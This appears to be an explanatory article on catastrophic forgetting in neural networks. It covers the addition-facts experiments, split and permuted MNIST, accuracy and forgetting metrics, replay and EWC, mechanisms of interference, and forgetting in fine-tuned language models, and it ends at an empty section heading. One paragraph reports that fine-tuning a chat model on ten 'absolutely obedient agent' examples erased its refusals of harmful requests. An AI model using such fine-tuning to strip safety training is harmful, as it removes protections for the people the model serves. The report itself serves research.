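# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks and its prevention by context-indexed and hashed memory

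## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how is it measured?

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is the sharp loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network trains on something new. A network that classifies one set of images almost perfectly can get most of them wrong after training briefly on a second set. Psychologists raised the problem in the late 1980s because they wanted to use neural networks as models of human memory, and people usually forget gradually. It is now also a practical problem. Companies that want a network to learn from new data often retrain it from scratch on the old and new data together.

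One family of remedies uses different parameters to store what the network learns in different contexts. A context is anything used to select a small set of parameters, such as a task label, the input itself or the last few words of a text. Training changes only the selected parameters. The main alternatives share all parameters across contexts and protect old knowledge in some other way.

### Training on tasks in sequence

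A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by numbers called weights, sums the products, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, written together as θ.

Training begins with random weights. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a batch of examples. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

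$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient ∇L(θ) by working backwards from the output layer. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

Training examples are normally shuffled, so each step reflects a mixture of everything the network has to learn. In sequential training, all the examples of task A come first, then all the examples of task B, and A's examples never return. The loss on B contains no term for A, and both tasks use the same weights, so the steps that improve performance on B can ruin performance on A. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the same network can learn both tasks if their examples alternate, so the forgetting isn't due to a lack of capacity. Continual learning is the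 field that tries to get good results from sequential data.

### The addition-facts experiment

Researchers expected from the start that training a network on one input would change its output on others, an effect called interference, but they expected the effect to be small. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed otherwise with an experiment on simple sums.

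Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt McCloskey and Cohen's network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each of the two digits in a sum had its own twelve input units, and the other four input units coded the arithmetic operation. Three neighbouring units out of the twelve were active for each digit, so 3 and 4 shared two active units while 3 and 8 shared none. The output used the same code, with twelve units for the tens column and twelve for the ones.

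The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9. Training continued until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 epochs. The network then trained on the 17 "twos" facts, 2+1 to 2+9 and 1+2 to 9+2, with no further practice on the ones. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that it then fell to 20% within five learning trials, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. This happened even though both sets included 1+2 and 2+1.

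Hetherington and Seidenberg reproduced the effect after removing the sums that the two sets shared, which left 16 in each. On average over five runs, the number of ones sums the network answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch of training on the twos, and to 2.8 after five. The results were essentially the same with 13, 25 or 50 hidden units.

McCloskey and Cohen also tested a network on a version of a classic memory experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which people learned pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the first list gradually, while the network forgot it catastrophically. The network's input included a pattern that marked which list was being used, but both lists shared the weights that processed this pattern, so the context marker did not give each list its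 own storage.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar result with a recognition task. He trained networks on items one after another, then tested whether their output distinguished studied items from new ones. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell old items from new also sometimes got worse with more learning, which does not happen in people. None of the several variants he tried, including one with prior learning and one with a context, solved these problems.

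Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the word "catastrophic" overstated the loss. They trained a network on the ones and then on the twos, until it got only 12.5% of the ones right. They then retrained it on the ones, mixed with a new set of "threes". It got 86.3% of the ones right after three epochs and 97.5% after five. Over the first 25 epochs, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, although the two sets were equally hard for an untrained network. Some trace of the old learning must have survived in the weights. Psychologists call this faster relearning "savings".

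They also tried a gentler schedule, closer to an arithmetic primer, which phased new sums in while it phased old ones out. At the end, 35 epochs (2,730 trials on other sums) after it last practiced the ones, the network still got 91% of them right. The severe forgetting therefore depends on training in strict blocks. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a model of how children learn, but strict blocks are the only option when old training data are gone or impractical to revisit. French adds that later experiments found cases of forgetting without such quick recovery.

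### What information is available at test time

Modern experiments use images more often than sums, and their results depend heavily on what information the system is given during testing. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts continual-learning problems into three scenarios on this basis. All three can use the same dataset, split MNIST.

MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* describes a version in which the first task is to tell 0 from 1, the second to tell 2 from 3, and so on. Suppose a network has trained on all five tasks in order and then receives an image of a 2.

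In task-incremental learning, the network also receives a task label, which here identifies the image as coming from the second pair, so the network only has to choose between 2 and 3. Usually each task has its own output units, and the label determines which ones are used.

In domain-incremental learning, the network gets no task label at test time, but the possible answers are the same for every task. The network has to classify each digit as the first or second of its pair, which for these pairs means even or odd. It does not have to identify which pair the digit came from.

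In class-incremental learning, the network also gets no task label, and it must choose among all ten digits. It has to distinguish digits it saw together in training, such as 2 and 3, as well as digits it never saw together, such as 2 and 7.

Let x be the input, c the task and y the answer within the task. In the three scenarios, the network must learn a function from (x, c) to y, from x to y, and from x to (c, y), respectively.

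Van de Ven and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the five pairs in sequence, with no protection against forgetting, using 20 random seeds. Average final accuracy was 84% in the task-incremental version, 60% in the domain-incremental version and 20% in the class-incremental version. Random guessing would give 50%, 50% and 10%. A network that got only the last two digits right would also score about 20%. Training on all the data at once gave more than 98% in each version, so the low scores came from training in sequence.

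A method that gives each task its own storage can select the right storage directly in the task-incremental scenario, because the task's identity is provided. In the other two scenarios, it must infer the right storage from the input and can get it wrong. A claim that a method "prevents forgetting" therefore means little without knowing which scenario it refers to.

The scenarios do not specify what happens during training. Most benchmarks have sharp boundaries between tasks and signal each one to the method. In "task-free" continual learning, the mixture of examples shifts gradually or old tasks come back, so a method that has to do something special at each boundary may lack the signal it needs.

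### Permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-100

Permuted MNIST makes many tasks out of one. For each task, the experimenter draws a random reordering of the 784 pixel positions and applies it to every image, keeping the labels unchanged. The reordered images look like noise to a person. But a fully connected network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, makes no use of which pixels are neighbours, so each task is exactly as hard as ordinary MNIST. Each task does need different weights, at least in the early layers. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) used this benchmark and found that, with plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first permutation fell soon after training on the second began.

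Permuted MNIST is usually a domain-incremental problem because the ten possible answers are the same in every task. It has become somewhat less popular because real-world images don't have their pixels scrambled this way. Rotated MNIST, in which each task rotates the digits by a fixed angle, is a milder version.

CIFAR-100 consists of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes with 500 training and 100 test images each. Split CIFAR-100 divides the classes into separate tasks, but papers set it up differently, so their accuracy figures are often not comparable. Van de Ven and colleagues used ten tasks of ten classes. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used 20 tasks of five classes and showed each training image only once. With a task label, random guessing scores 10% in the first version and 20% in the second. The ten-task experiments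 also started with image-processing layers already trained on a similar dataset, and kept those layers fixed.

### Average accuracy, forgetting and backward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed a bookkeeping scheme that most later work follows in some form. After each task, test the network on all T tasks, and write the results into a matrix R. The entry R<sub>i,j</sub> is the accuracy on task j just after training on task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks of two classes each, so that guessing gives 0.50:

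| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i} = \frac{0.70+0.60+0.95}{3} = 0.75$$

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the network learned it, which is the entry on the diagonal:

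$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right) = \frac{(0.70-0.80)+(0.60-0.90)}{2} = -0.20$$

A negative value means that later training did harm on balance, and a positive one that it helped. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato treat a large negative value as catastrophic forgetting itself, but *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) lists forgetting as a separate metric. The usual formula for forgetting measures the fall from the best accuracy the network ever had on a task before the final stage:

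$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}\right) = \frac{(0.90-0.70)+(0.90-0.60)}{2} = 0.25$$

Backward transfer and forgetting differ here because the score on task 1 rose from 0.80 to 0.90 after training on task 2, then fell to 0.70 after training on task 3. Backward transfer shows a loss of 0.10 from the original score of 0.80, while forgetting shows a loss of 0.20 from the peak of 0.90. When every task scores highest right after its own training, forgetting equals backward transfer with the sign reversed.

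None of these measures is much use alone. An average accuracy of 50% on two tasks could come from a network that kept the first task perfectly but never learned the second, or from one that learned the second perfectly but completely forgot the first. A network can also avoid forgetting and still perform poorly. On 20 rotated-digit tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each task its own small network and measured a backward transfer of zero, but average accuracy was only 0.56, compared with 0.83 for one larger network trained on all the data shuffled together. Forgetting also depends on the amount of training. When a single network with no protection against forgetting made five passes over each task instead of one, its backward transfer fell from −0.08 to −0.40.

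How much a network has forgotten also depends on the accuracy it would get by guessing. In the example above, accuracy on task 2 ends at 0.60. Guessing would give 0.50, so the network has lost three quarters of the accuracy above guessing that it had gained on that task.

### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The two standard alternatives to separate storage both leave every weight open to every task.

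Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. In the simplest form the system keeps a small buffer of old examples, draws some of them at every step, and adds their loss to the loss on the new data:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{current}}(\theta) + L_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

Replaying stored examples approximates shuffled training, in which forgetting does not occur. The gentler arithmetic schedule worked for the same reason. The buffer of stored examples can be small. In van de Ven and colleagues' split MNIST experiments, it held 100 images per digit, or under 2% of the training set. Retaining something seems to take much less practice than learning it. Generative replay replaces the buffer with a second model trained to imitate the old data, so its performance is limited by the quality of the imitations.

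Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced gradient episodic memory (GEM) along with their metrics. Before each step, GEM computes the gradient g on the new data and a gradient g<sub>k</sub> on the buffer's examples from each old task k. If the inner product of g and g<sub>k</sub> is negative, the step would raise the loss on task k, so GEM replaces g with the nearest vector whose inner product with every old gradient is zero or positive.

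The obvious cost of replay is that someone has to keep old data and go on computing with it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered this impractical for large numbers of tasks, since the store grows with each one, and proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead. EWC keeps no examples. It adds a penalty for changing weights that were important for earlier tasks. While the network learns task B after task A, it minimises

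$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

L<sub>B</sub> is the ordinary loss on task B, and θ*<sub>A,i</sub> is the value that weight i had at the end of task A. F<sub>i</sub> is the importance of that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring with stiffness F<sub>i</sub> that pulls each weight back to its old value. If λ = 1 and two weights each move 0.5 from their old values, a weight with an importance of 10 adds 1.25 to the loss, while one with an importance of 0.1 adds 0.0125. Training on B will therefore mostly change the less important weight.

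EWC measures each weight's importance by its Fisher information, estimated at the end of task A. To compute this, it averages over examples from the task the squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's answer with respect to that weight. A high value means that a small change in the weight would change the network's answers a lot.

The squared form of the penalty follows from Bayes' rule. If the data for A and B are independent, then

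$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on B, and the last does not depend on θ. The middle term contains everything the network learned from A, but it is too complicated to compute exactly. EWC therefore approximates p(θ | D<sub>A</sub>) by a bell curve around θ*<sub>A</sub>, with a separate width for each weight, which makes the logarithm a quadratic.

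On permuted MNIST, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with a penalty that was equally strong for all weights. The uniform penalty preserved much of task A but left too little freedom to learn task B, whereas EWC managed both. EWC's estimates of importance are rough, though. In another test, on a network that played an Atari video game, the team added noise only to combinations of weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information. The noise should not have affected scores, but they dropped as much as when the important weights merely received less noise. EWC's performance also depends on the scenario. On split MNIST, it reached 99% accuracy with a task label but about 21% in the class-incremental version, barely better than training without protection.

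### Terms for language models

Much of the recent work on forgetting concerns language models. A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and it learns by predicting the next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer typically has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token position separately. Between layers, the model represents each position as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called the hidden state.

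Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It is sequential training, as in the addition experiment, with the original training as task A, and it can cause forgetting in the same way.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a kind of fine-tuning that trains fewer weights. It freezes a weight matrix W of the model and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Because W never changes, removing B and A restores the original model exactly. However, training the same B and A on two tasks in turn can still overwrite what the model learned from the first.

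## Why does learning a new task overwrite an old one?

Hinton and colleagues expected the weight changes for a new task to cancel out. Whether they do depends on the angle between the gradients for the old and new tasks.

### How one training step affects another example

Suppose a network has already learned example a and now takes one gradient step on example b. The step moves the weights by −η∇L<sub>b</sub>(θ), where L<sub>b</sub> is the loss on b. For a small step, the change in any function is roughly its gradient multiplied by the movement, so the loss on a changes by

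$$L_a(\theta-\eta\nabla L_b)-L_a(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_a(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_b(\theta)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, learning b also improves performance on a. If it is negative, learning b worsens performance on a, and GEM checks for this before each step. A weight contributes to the sum only if it affects the loss on both examples. Hinton was in effect guessing that the positive and negative contributions would roughly balance.

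A network with only two weights is enough to demonstrate forgetting. Let its output be w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> and its loss be half the squared error. The gradient is then the error (output minus target) times the input. Task A has input (1, 1) and target 1. Both weights start at zero and rise by the same amount at every step, so training ends at (0.5, 0.5).

Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0. The network's output on B starts at 0.5, so training lowers w<sub>1</sub> to 0. It doesn't change w<sub>2</sub>, because that weight's input is 0. The weights end at (0, 0.5), which lowers the output on A from 1 to 0.5. The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks, and training that alternates between A and B converges to them.

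The first step on B raises the loss on A very little. At (0.5, 0.5) the loss on A is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, and so is the dot product of that gradient with the gradient for B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step lowers w<sub>1</sub> to 0.45 and the output on A to 0.95. The gradient for A is now −0.05 × (1, 1), the gradient for B is 0.45 × (1, 0), and their dot product is −0.0225. Every later step on B also raises the loss on A.

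Nothing is lost if B's input is (1, −1) instead. With a target of 0, the output is already correct. Even with a target of 1, training moves the weights to (1, 0), which still gives an output of 1 on A. In this linear network, a step on b changes the output on a by

$$\Delta f(a)=-\eta\,\big(f(b)-y_b\big)\,(x_a\cdot x_b)$$

where y<sub>b</sub> is the target for b. The dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is zero, so training on one has no effect on the other.

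### Overlapping hidden activations

In a network with hidden layers, the output weights receive hidden activations instead of the raw input, so the overlap that matters there is between hidden activations. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, derived the corresponding formula for a network whose hidden layers stay fixed after the first task. If g<sub>μ</sub>(x) is the activation of hidden unit μ on input x, a step on the second task changes the output on an old input x by

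$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')},\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x')$$

The first sum runs over the new training examples x′. If Θ is zero for every pair of an old and a new input, the outputs on old inputs cannot change, no matter how much the output weights change.

In the early 1990s, French had blamed forgetting on this kind of overlap. In an ordinary network, each input activates many hidden units, and each unit responds to many inputs. Suppose an old input produces the hidden activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and a new one produces (0, 1, 1, 0). Training on the new input changes the output weights of the second and third units, and the old input also uses the second. If the new input produced (0, 0, 1, 1) instead, training on it would not change the output weights that the old input uses. French's difficulty was that shared units also let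 a network apply what it has learned from one input to a similar one.

Overlap doesn't always cause forgetting. If the second task is identical to the first, the overlap is total, but more training on it causes none.

### Bias towards recent classes

New classes create a further problem in the output layer. A classifier usually computes a score z<sub>k</sub> for each class k and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

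$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient with respect to z<sub>k</sub> is p<sub>k</sub> − 1 for the correct class and p<sub>k</sub> for every other class. Each training step therefore raises the score of the correct class and lowers all the others.

Suppose a network has learned the digits 0 to 7 and now trains only on 8s and 9s. Every example lowers the score for "2" a little, and none raises it. Each score includes a bias, a learned number that doesn't depend on the image, so the score for "2" also falls on images of 2s. If such an image originally scored 4 for "2" and 1 for "8", and training lowers the bias for "2" by 2 and raises the bias for "8" by 2, the scores become 2 and 3. The network now classifies the image as an 8, even if its hidden layers haven't changed.

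This bias can explain the 20% accuracy of unprotected networks on class-incremental split MNIST. It can't arise in the same way when each task has its own output units, because later tasks don't train the output units of earlier ones.

### Changed weights and changed inputs

A layer's output can also change because of training elsewhere in the network. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, a study of drift in language models with and without n-gram tables, splits the change into two parts. Let K be a layer's inputs for some fixed set of examples and W its weights, so that its output is Y = KW. Then

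$$Y_{\text{new}}-Y_{\text{old}}=K_{\text{old}}\,(W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}})+(K_{\text{new}}-K_{\text{old}})\,W_{\text{new}}$$

The first term is the effect of the changed weights on the old inputs. The second is the effect of the changed inputs from earlier layers.

Freezing a layer keeps its output fixed only if all the layers before it are frozen too, because training those layers can change its input. For example, a layer with a single weight of 5 and an input of 2 has an output of 10. If later training changes the input to 3 and the weight to 4, the output becomes 12. The changed weight accounts for 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 of the difference, and the changed input for (3 − 2) × 4 = 4. If the weight had stayed frozen at 5, the output would have risen to 15.

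The effect of a change in the hidden state depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose the output layer is frozen and the hidden state entering it changes by e. Wu shows that the correct answer's lead over a rival then changes by exactly (u<sub>y</sub> − u<sub>c</sub>) · e, where u<sub>y</sub> and u<sub>c</sub> are the output weights for the correct answer and the rival. A small change along u<sub>y</sub> − u<sub>c</sub> can therefore alter the answer, even though a large one at right angles to it has no effect on the lead.

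### Which layers change most

Ramasesh and colleagues looked for the source of forgetting in three kinds of image network. They trained each network on five classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then on the other five, with separate output units for each task. They compared each layer's activations on the same images before and after the second task. The activations barely changed in layers near the input but changed a lot in layers near the output.

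Restoring the upper layers to their weights from the end of the first task raised first-task accuracy significantly more than restoring the lower layers did. Freezing the lowest layers during training on the second task hardly reduced accuracy on that task, so the network could reuse them unchanged. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and replay both reduced forgetting mainly by keeping the upper layers more stable.

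The second task's output units also contributed to the forgetting. They start with random weights, which initially send large errors back through the network. When the team trained only these units for up to five epochs before training the rest of the network, the network forgot less of the first task and learned the second about as well.

### Task similarity

Two of the team's experiments on similarity seemed to contradict each other. In the first, the network learned to tell apart either two animals or two objects, and it forgot less if the second task was of the same kind. In the other, the network first learned four classes, two of animals and two of objects. A second task with two new animals then damaged the animal classes more than the object classes.

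Ramasesh and colleagues attribute both results to the features the network had learned. A network trained only to tell animals apart has not learned to separate animals from objects, so its hidden activations for the two overlap. Training on the four-class task does separate them, so later training on animals interferes less with classifying objects. On this account, forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity, when the hidden activations overlap but the two tasks need different outputs.

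They tested this by blending images and labels from the first task with those from a dissimilar second task in varying proportions. Forgetting peaked at an intermediate blend. The two-weight network shows the same pattern. Repeating task A or training on (1, −1) leaves the output on A unchanged, while training on (1, 0) halves it.

### Lost or inaccessible knowledge

A network can have low accuracy on an old task and still have the knowledge the task requires. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of training that only shuffles the order of the last hidden layer's units. The old output weights would then connect to the wrong units and accuracy would collapse, although no information would have disappeared.

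A linear probe tests for this. The experimenter freezes the network, trains a new linear classifier on its hidden activations using data from the old task, and measures the classifier's accuracy. Ramasesh and colleagues ran this test after their networks had learned the second half of CIFAR-10. As a control, they trained linear classifiers on the activations of untrained networks.

| First-task accuracy | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
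|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear classifier on activations after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

Most of the information was still in the network. But these classifiers could use activations from all its layers, and they relied more on the earlier ones after forgetting. The layers near the output may therefore still have been damaged.

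Davari and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers in turn. Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily, but probe accuracy fell much less and could rival that of networks trained with methods designed to prevent forgetting. A strong EWC penalty preserved the most, but the network then reached only 38.3% on the birds when it learned them, compared with 54.5% for plain training.

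The two teams also reached different conclusions about network size. Ramasesh and colleagues found that widening a network barely changed the percentage drop in ordinary accuracy, even with about ten times as many parameters. Davari and colleagues measured forgetting with probes and found clearly less of it in wider and deeper networks. Larger networks may retain more information without keeping it any better connected to their outputs.

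Probes can understate forgetting, since training one requires labelled data from the old task. Some information also seems to be permanently lost. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tested whether a linear transformation could map a network's new activations back onto its old ones. The transformation restored most of the lost probe accuracy on two image datasets, but recovery was complete for only one training method, which penalises changes in the network's outputs.

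### Spurious forgetting in language models

Language models can lose access to knowledge quickly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they fine-tuned it again on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

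To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Retraining on one person's birthday can't reveal another's, so any recovery had to come from facts still stored in the model. The retraining restored accuracy to nearly 100% when the model had trained on the new people for only 150 steps, and to 96% when it had completed that training. The model still had the facts but no longer used them to answer the old questions, which the researchers call "spurious forgetting."

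Safety training can be lost in the same way. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to act as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on refusals of ten harmful requests brought the score back to about 99%.

Zheng and colleagues trace forgetting mainly to the bottom layers, and Ramasesh and colleagues trace it to the top ones. In Zheng's experiments, freezing the bottom layers and stopping training early raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, while replaying a stored 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Changes that start in the bottom layers and travel upwards could explain part of the disagreement, because the top layers' activations would then change most. They can't explain all of it, because Ramasesh and colleagues also recovered accuracy by restoring the top layers' weights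 directly. The two groups used very different models and tasks, and the best place to intervene may depend on both.

Freezing layers doesn't always help. In a test where a model had to learn a series of corrected facts, freezing six layers from the start lowered the success rate from 62% to 51%. Freezing one layer after the first set of facts raised it to 71%.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed mechanism. Its experiments also used invented biographies, but split the possible answers to each question into two groups, one for people in set A and the other for people in set B. After the model had learned both sets, the researchers trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's group. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The model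 never saw A again during this training. When the new answers came from both groups, recall of A and B declined steadily.

A smaller network reproduced the collapse and recovery. Each fact had an input pattern, or key, made of a component common to all facts and a component of its own:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here μ is the common component, e<sub>i</sub> is a random component specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys share. The dot product of two keys is about α, so training on any new fact also moves the hidden states for all the old ones. Because the new answers all lie in one group, these movements add up to a shared shift towards that group, which favours the new answers over A's, much as the output layer's constants favour recent classes.

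The recovery depends on normalisation, a step also found in transformers, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because that length is fixed, the shared shift shrinks the part of the hidden state that identifies each fact as it grows. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, this shrinkage starts to impair recall of them too, so training reverses the shift and the old facts return. Without normalisation, recall of A collapsed and never recovered.

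In the transformer, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in output scores across A's facts and subtracted it from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which they attribute to changes specific to each fact.

They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. Its recall of real facts collapsed and then recovered as it learned randomly assigned facts about invented people. Recall did not recover when the model learned the makers of real products, perhaps because the type of product is a clue to its maker, so the shared shift remained useful. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update still restored recall of most of the old facts. This is good evidence that the shift was hiding them, but it comes from only one pretrained model.

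### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The training method also affects how much a language model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, usually written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training a model on answers generated by its current version is called on-policy training.

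Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the older scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lowered the older scores much more, especially when the new task was mathematics.

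They found that forgetting closely tracked how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Here π<sub>0</sub>(y | x) and π(y | x) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to answer y for prompt x. The team averaged the divergence over prompts from the new task, so the measurement needed no old data.

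In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, then tested how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose the original network gives an image of a 4 a probability of 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for "2" and 0.2 for odd digits. The nearest fully correct solution reduces the probability of odd digits to zero and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised labels might instead train the network to answer "0" for every even digit, which is just as correct but much further from the original probabilities.

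KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. Supervised training on the labels closest to the original network's answers produced even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of target answers mattered more than the algorithm.

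Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning converges to the fully successful solution nearest to the original model. Their proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>), which explained 93% of the variation in the digit experiment. They do not explain why a larger change on the new task should damage performance on old tasks. Part of the reason may be the softmax gradient. Training on an answer that already has a probability of 0.9 produces an error of only 0.1, while training on one with a probability of 0.01 produces an error of 0.99.

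*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a simple mathematical model. Supervised training also fits the style of the example answers, and this can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks, even if every example answer is correct.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They too attribute it to on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model generated at the start of each epoch also substantially reduced forgetting, so the model doesn't have to generate fresh answers at every step.

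Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute the size of this advantage. They argue that earlier comparisons often used settings that made supervised fine-tuning look worse than it had to. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance. They also reran one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons and found settings at which supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

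The main comparison, however, was with on-policy self-distillation, in which the model generates answers and learns from a copy of itself that can see the example answer. On US bar exam questions, the on-policy method was still clearly better. When the loss of earlier abilities was limited to 3 points, it gained 18.5 points on the exam, while supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. Careful tuning therefore removes much of the difference on some tasks but not on others.

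The link between drift and forgetting may also be less simple than Shenfeld and colleagues suggest. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models whose answers had drifted almost equally far, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy. The one trained with supervised fine-tuning kept 83% of its earlier performance, and the one trained on-policy kept 95%. The experiment was small, and it measured drift differently, so it doesn't directly refute the KL result.

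Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting, even when the set of training problems never changes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a problem provides no training signal if the model's attempts all succeed or all fail. As the model improves, the problems it learns from change, and so do the answers it generates.

To isolate this effect, they saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning of fresh copies of the original model. They trained one copy on the answers in the order the run had produced them and another on the same answers shuffled. They then measured how far final accuracy on each problem was below its earlier peak. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on coding, the average drop was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled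 order. Final accuracy was 53.2% with the original order and 57.0% with the shuffled order. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject, although it gave higher final accuracy in two of them.

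## How does separate storage for each context prevent overwriting?

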